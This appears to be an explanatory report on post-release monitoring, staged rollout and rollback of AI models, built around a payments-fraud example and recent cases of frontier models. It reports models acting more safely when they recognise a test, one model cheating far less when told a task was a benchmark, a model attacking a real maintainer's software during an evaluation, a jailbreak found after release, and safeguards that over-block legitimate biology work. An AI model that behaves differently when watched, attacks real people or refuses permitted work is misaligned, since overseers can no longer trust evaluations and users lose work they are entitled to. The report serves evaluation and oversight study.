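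### The European duty to monitor

The AI Act also requires providers, the companies that develop or sell high-risk systems, to monitor them after sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs a written monitoring plan and, where relevant, must examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

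The current status of this duty is confusing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union law that took effect on July 27, 2026, amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 72 |
| September 2, 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
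| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The postponement doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the monitoring duty as in force since August 2, 2026 for AI in regulated products. By this reading, the law brought the duty forward, although it was intended to give companies more time.

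The duty probably binds few companies yet. Providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the rules that define a high-risk system are delayed just as long. The European Union has also exempted systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the exemption covers any high-risk system sold today, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone, even when they need major repairs.

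The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the amendments did not change the Act's core obligations, so companies selling high-risk systems should expect to need a monitoring plan eventually. The payments company probably won't need one, because a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud isn't high-risk under the Act, according to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. A model that judged whether customers were creditworthy would be high-risk, and financial institutions can build monitoring of such models into the internal controls that financial law already requires.

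### Revising the failure list after an incident

An incident can show what the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) missed, so the team should review the analysis once the system is working again. Suppose version 12's extra missed frauds all came from merchants who had recently joined. The team had tested the results by merchant group, but had grouped these merchants with many others under "other", where the decline in detection didn't stand out. Then the rollback failed because version 11 couldn't read amounts in cents.

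The failure "new version worse for one group" was already on the list, with a severity of 5, an occurrence of 5 and, because of the test, a detection score of 3. The team raises severity to 7 because this version let through 100 extra frauds a day instead of seven, and raises detection to 6 because the test missed the problem. It keeps occurrence at 5, although this was the second bad release in a year and the team had expected one. If such releases occur independently at an average of one a year, 26% of years will have two or more.

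The failed rollback wasn't on the list. The team gives it a 4 for occurrence. Severity is 7 because the company has to rely on its backup rule while engineers look for a working model, and detection is 9 because nobody finds out that a rollback doesn't work until they need it.

| Failure | RPN before the incident | RPN after the incident | New safeguard | RPN with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
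| New version worse for one group | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 | 7 × 5 × 6 = 210 | Test recent merchants separately | 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 |
| Old version can't read current data | Not listed | 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 | Rehearse the rollback every month | 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 |

The team should also ask where else the same kind of failure could happen. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic concentrated on testing the systems that serve its models. The faults of 2026 came from settings, session handling and a prompt in the product built on top of those systems, and the company's evaluations again failed to reproduce them at first. A payments company that has just had a failure caused by a change from dollars to cents should check time zones, country codes and every other format that two versions might read differently.

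Finally, the team can test a new safeguard on the incident that prompted it. Anthropic reran its code review software on the changes that had introduced the bug in Claude's reasoning history. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more of its code. One known bug is a small test, and it doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms about good code. But if a safeguard misses the fault it was meant to catch, the team has no reason to lower that failure mode's detection score.

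## Failures that monitoring and gradual release may not stop in time

Canary releases, monitoring and rollback are all part of a plan to release a model on a small scale, watch it, and then expand the release. This plan works only if four assumptions are true.

1. The failure appears while the release is still small.
2. The company's measurements register it.
3. The company can undo the harm or afford it.
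4. The system behaves the same way at full scale.

All four conditions hold for the new fraud model that misses 40% of fraud instead of 30%. It starts missing extra frauds on the first day, and disputes reveal them. The 43 that get through in a short trial cost $4,300, and the model would miss the same share if it handled every payment. Other failures don't meet all four conditions.

### Failures that need time or scale to appear

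Suppose the payments company's new data preparation code compares each card's spending with its spending on the same date a year earlier. The year before a leap year has no February 29, so on that date the code returns zero for the earlier spending, and every customer seems to have suddenly started spending. If the company releases the code in March and expands its use over six weeks, every step will go well. The fault could appear years later, when every payment depends on the code.

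Other failures appear only at high volume. The current model sends 0.5% of payments to reviewers, who can handle 5,000 a day. If a new version sends 2%, a 1% canary adds only 150 cases a day, which the reviewers can clear with some overtime. At full scale it would add 15,000. An engineer could calculate this, but a queue-length alarm might not go off until after the expansion.

A slower rollout would not help with either fault. The company could find the first by running the code on invented dates, and the second with a load test. For failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, OpenAI recommends adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke the failure. It regards Deployment Simulation, its method of replaying past conversations with a new model, as a complement to such testing.

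### Models that recognise tests

The fraud model gives a payment the same score whether or not the payment is part of a test. But a large language model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case the measurements accurately describe its behaviour during testing but not in deployment.

Developers have reported for some time that models can show awareness of being tested. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators had found such awareness in about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

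Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, has higher figures from a different kind of measurement. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's belief that it is in a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique, gives the shares of transcripts with such scores.

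| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic acknowledges that the 5.2 models voice suspicion that they are being tested more often than its other recent models do, which makes their behaviour in real settings harder to assess. It expects the problem to grow, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

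We can't tell from the 43% how much the tests understate bad behaviour. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The size could vary a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test transcripts, but never in the 43% where it recognises the test. Its rate in the other 57% is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%, so the test result is too low by a factor of less than two. But if the model recognises nearly all the tests that involve serious temptations, we learn almost nothing from the results about how it would handle a real one.

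One small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available form of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

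The Deployment Simulation results for GPT-5.2 are more reassuring, within limits. The model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as test-like. In an even mix of real and simulated conversations, those labels would be right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with about 97% if traditional tests replaced the simulated conversations. OpenAI also searched the model's written reasoning for statements about being in a test and for any thoughts about oversight, and found similar rates in real and simulated traffic.

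This is good evidence that GPT-5.2's good behaviour in the simulation wasn't just a response to recognising it as a simulation. It doesn't show that the model behaves well in deployment or that it would behave the same way if it did recognise a test, and it doesn't cover later models. Ordinary conversations contain few of the situations that matter most, such as a chance to do serious damage unobserved, and those situations may look like tests even when they are real.

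A model can mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. No one was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

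Anthropic replies that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the company's public products have extra safeguards. This is plausible, but it depends on how people use the model and whether the safeguards work.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The third premise is about what happens after a company notices a failure. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), divides the problem into two settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few individual decisions matter little compared with the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. People can then correct errors as they appear. In a high-stakes setting, a single error may cause unacceptable harm.

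Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before a retrained model can take over, and T the total number of decisions. The goal in a low-stakes setting is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always does what people intend, to at most a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

If T becomes four times as large, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. If the inputs change, the model may do badly until retraining catches up. This is useful only when ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The supporting mathematics covers simple kinds of model. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it.

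Fraud scoring is roughly low-stakes for the payments company. If a new version missed all the fraud that the old one caught, 700 cases a day at $100 each, and nobody noticed for 45 days, the cost would be $3.15 million, which a large company can survive. The stakes may be much higher for a customer whose card stops working at a hospital abroad, which is one reason to decide whose losses count before calling a setting low-stakes.

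Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that can delete records, and one action in 10 million wipes out both the records and their backups. At a million actions a day, this happens about every ten days. A canary release that handles 1% of actions for 30 days covers 300,000 actions, so it has only a 3% chance of revealing the fault. Closer monitoring doesn't help, because the first sign of the fault is the loss of the records and their backups.

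The bank could instead keep a copy of its records where the agent can't reach it. The same mistake would then set the bank back a day's work, and gradual release would make sense again. Limits and confirmations that contain a single bad decision are therefore most valuable where monitoring is least likely to stop the harm in time.

Low-stakes settings, as Christiano defines them, aren't necessarily safe, because a situation can get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand well enough to object to. In a mild example, a fraud model stops gift-card fraud, no longer has examples of it to train on, and then loses the ability to detect it. The definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people, because either would leave people unable to correct anything.

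### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't roll back the release. The developer can publish a better version, but copies of the old one remain. In the formula for expected harm, R, the number of days until the fix, has no upper limit for people who keep using the old weights. D, the number of days until somebody notices, may grow too, because the developer no longer sees what people ask the model to do. Users can also remove the developer's filters or train the model further.

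Restricting who may download a model's weights does not reliably keep them from spreading. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it, lets hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines, and prevents anyone from changing the model without the user's knowledge, as can happen with a rented one. For many models these advantages will outweigh the risk. But the developer has to do its testing before publishing, because a staged rollout can't limit access to a file once anyone can copy it.

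### Attackers and users who adapt

The fourth premise often fails because people respond to a release. Suppose a payments company's new version approves a kind of fraudulent payment that the old version blocks. During a 1% canary, the fraud works on only one card in a hundred, so thieves have little reason to look for it. They have a good reason once the new version handles every payment and the fraud works on every card, but by then the canary is over.

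Claude Fable 5 is a similar case. Anthropic says that before the model's release on June 9, 2026, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and found none, though the UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. By July 1, the US government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic had suspended the model and brought it back with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

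Even careful testing could have produced the earlier result. By the rule used for canaries, 1,000 hours without a success is still compatible with one success every 333 hours, and a popular model's users can together spend far longer than that on their first morning. The 99% figure also doesn't show how well the classifier will do against the next technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before people use them widely, and it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days partly to help catch them.

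Users with no bad intentions also adapt. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not resemble what people will ask of a more capable model, or of one with a new tool. If customers learn that a chatbot can now handle their tax returns, replaying last month's recipe questions won't reveal its arithmetic mistakes.

### Many systems that share one model

A failure can also become more harmful when many companies use the same model. Suppose each card company wrongly refuses 5% of travellers. If the companies' models make mistakes independently, 0.25% of travellers with cards from two companies will have both refused (0.05 × 0.05). If both companies use the same model with the same inputs, 5% will have both refused, 20 times as many.

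A canary release at either company would not reveal this failure. While only one company is testing the model, a traveller whose card is refused pays with the other company's card and so doesn't complain. The harm appears only after the second company has also switched, and by then each company's own figures look normal.

Buying models from different suppliers helps, but perhaps less than it seems. The problems Järviniemi and colleagues found were most prominent in Mythos 5, but they saw similar results in models from other providers. Similar training can give models the same weaknesses, as with a backup trained on the same data as the fraud model. A language model that checks another model's answer may therefore make the same mistake and accept it.

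Companies that share a supplier could at least update at different times. If ten of them switched to a new version one week apart, the first would have nine weeks to find a fault before the last was exposed to it. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version running and the companies tell one another about incidents.

### Release by type of user

A canary release to a random 1% of users reaches about 1% of the people who want to do harm. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users would use a new ability to commit a serious crime. The release has a 63% chance of giving the ability to at least one of them. Even one may be too many, so for dangerous abilities some developers choose the first users by who they are and what they need.

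OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early and partial example. The company feared that people would use the language model to mass-produce misleading text. In February it published only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. It gave selected research partners earlier access to larger versions so they could study possible misuse. In August, two outside researchers published their own copy of the full-sized model. By the November release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time, but this outcome doesn't show whether the caution prevented harm or was unnecessary.

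Anthropic now applies the idea to a single model, with different safeguards for different users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use it. The arrangement developed over about seven months.

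| Date in 2026 | General public | Selected users |
|---|---|---|
| April | No access | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Fable 5, with safeguards | Mythos 5, at first for existing partners |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch | Mythos 5.1, for vetted people and organisations |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2, with safeguards | Mythos 5.2, through expanded verification programmes |

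The preview went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Most defended against cyberattacks or made software that many others depend on. They could find and repair weaknesses before the public had a model of similar ability, while Anthropic worked on its safeguards.

When a classifier detects a restricted request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The payments company uses the same kind of abstention and fallback, but its trigger is the model's uncertainty about the answer rather than the danger of the request.

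Releasing a model only to selected users protects against misuse by people, but it does much less to prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative. The UK AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, and Mythos 5 still tried to attack a stranger's software during its test. Selected users therefore need secure test environments and limits on what the model can access, just as other users do.

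### Objections to selected access

The most obvious complaint is that selection is unfair. A large bank can get the best tool for defending its computers, while a small hospital facing the same attackers may not know how to apply. A private company decides who counts as trustworthy, in consultation with one government. The safeguards on the public version also affect users unequally. Anthropic reported in June that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but most requests about biology and chemistry did trigger one. The average hides how heavily the safeguards affect people who work in those fields, just as the payments company's total hid its failures with one group of merchants.

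Anthropic replies that it chose broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner, and intended to narrow them. It has partly done so. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve medicine or weapons. From Fable 5.1 onwards, anyone could use the model to look for weaknesses in source code. According to Deutscher, Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt. Without Fable 5.1's error rate, that percentage doesn't show how many people the model still turns away.

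These changes address a biology student's complaint better than a virologist's, because the virologist's ordinary work is what the safeguards are meant to block. Fair access for the virologist depends on the verification programme. Anthropic could make the programme fairer by publishing its criteria, how long decisions take and how many applicants it rejects, and by allowing appeals.

Another objection is that developers widen access on little evidence. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. Months of good conduct by the first users are also weak evidence of how a general release will go, because security professionals who signed an agreement won't attack the safeguards as the public will.

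Tests of dangerous abilities also have weaknesses. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its higher threshold for biological risk. But he wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Setting a pass mark before the test, as the payments company did for its regression tests, would at least answer the first point.

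Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes the company's judgement on biological risk as somewhat uncertain, and the company is keeping Fable 5's biological safeguards in place. The card also raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Keeping a safety margin is a sensible response to uncertainty, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's judgement of how large it should be.

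Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims about how often its model fails. OpenAI tested whether auditors without access to its private data could forecast a model's behaviour from 100,000 public chatbot conversations. Their forecasts would have been off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Such forecasts are accurate enough to expose a developer that badly misreported the rate of a common fault, but not the rate of a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations.
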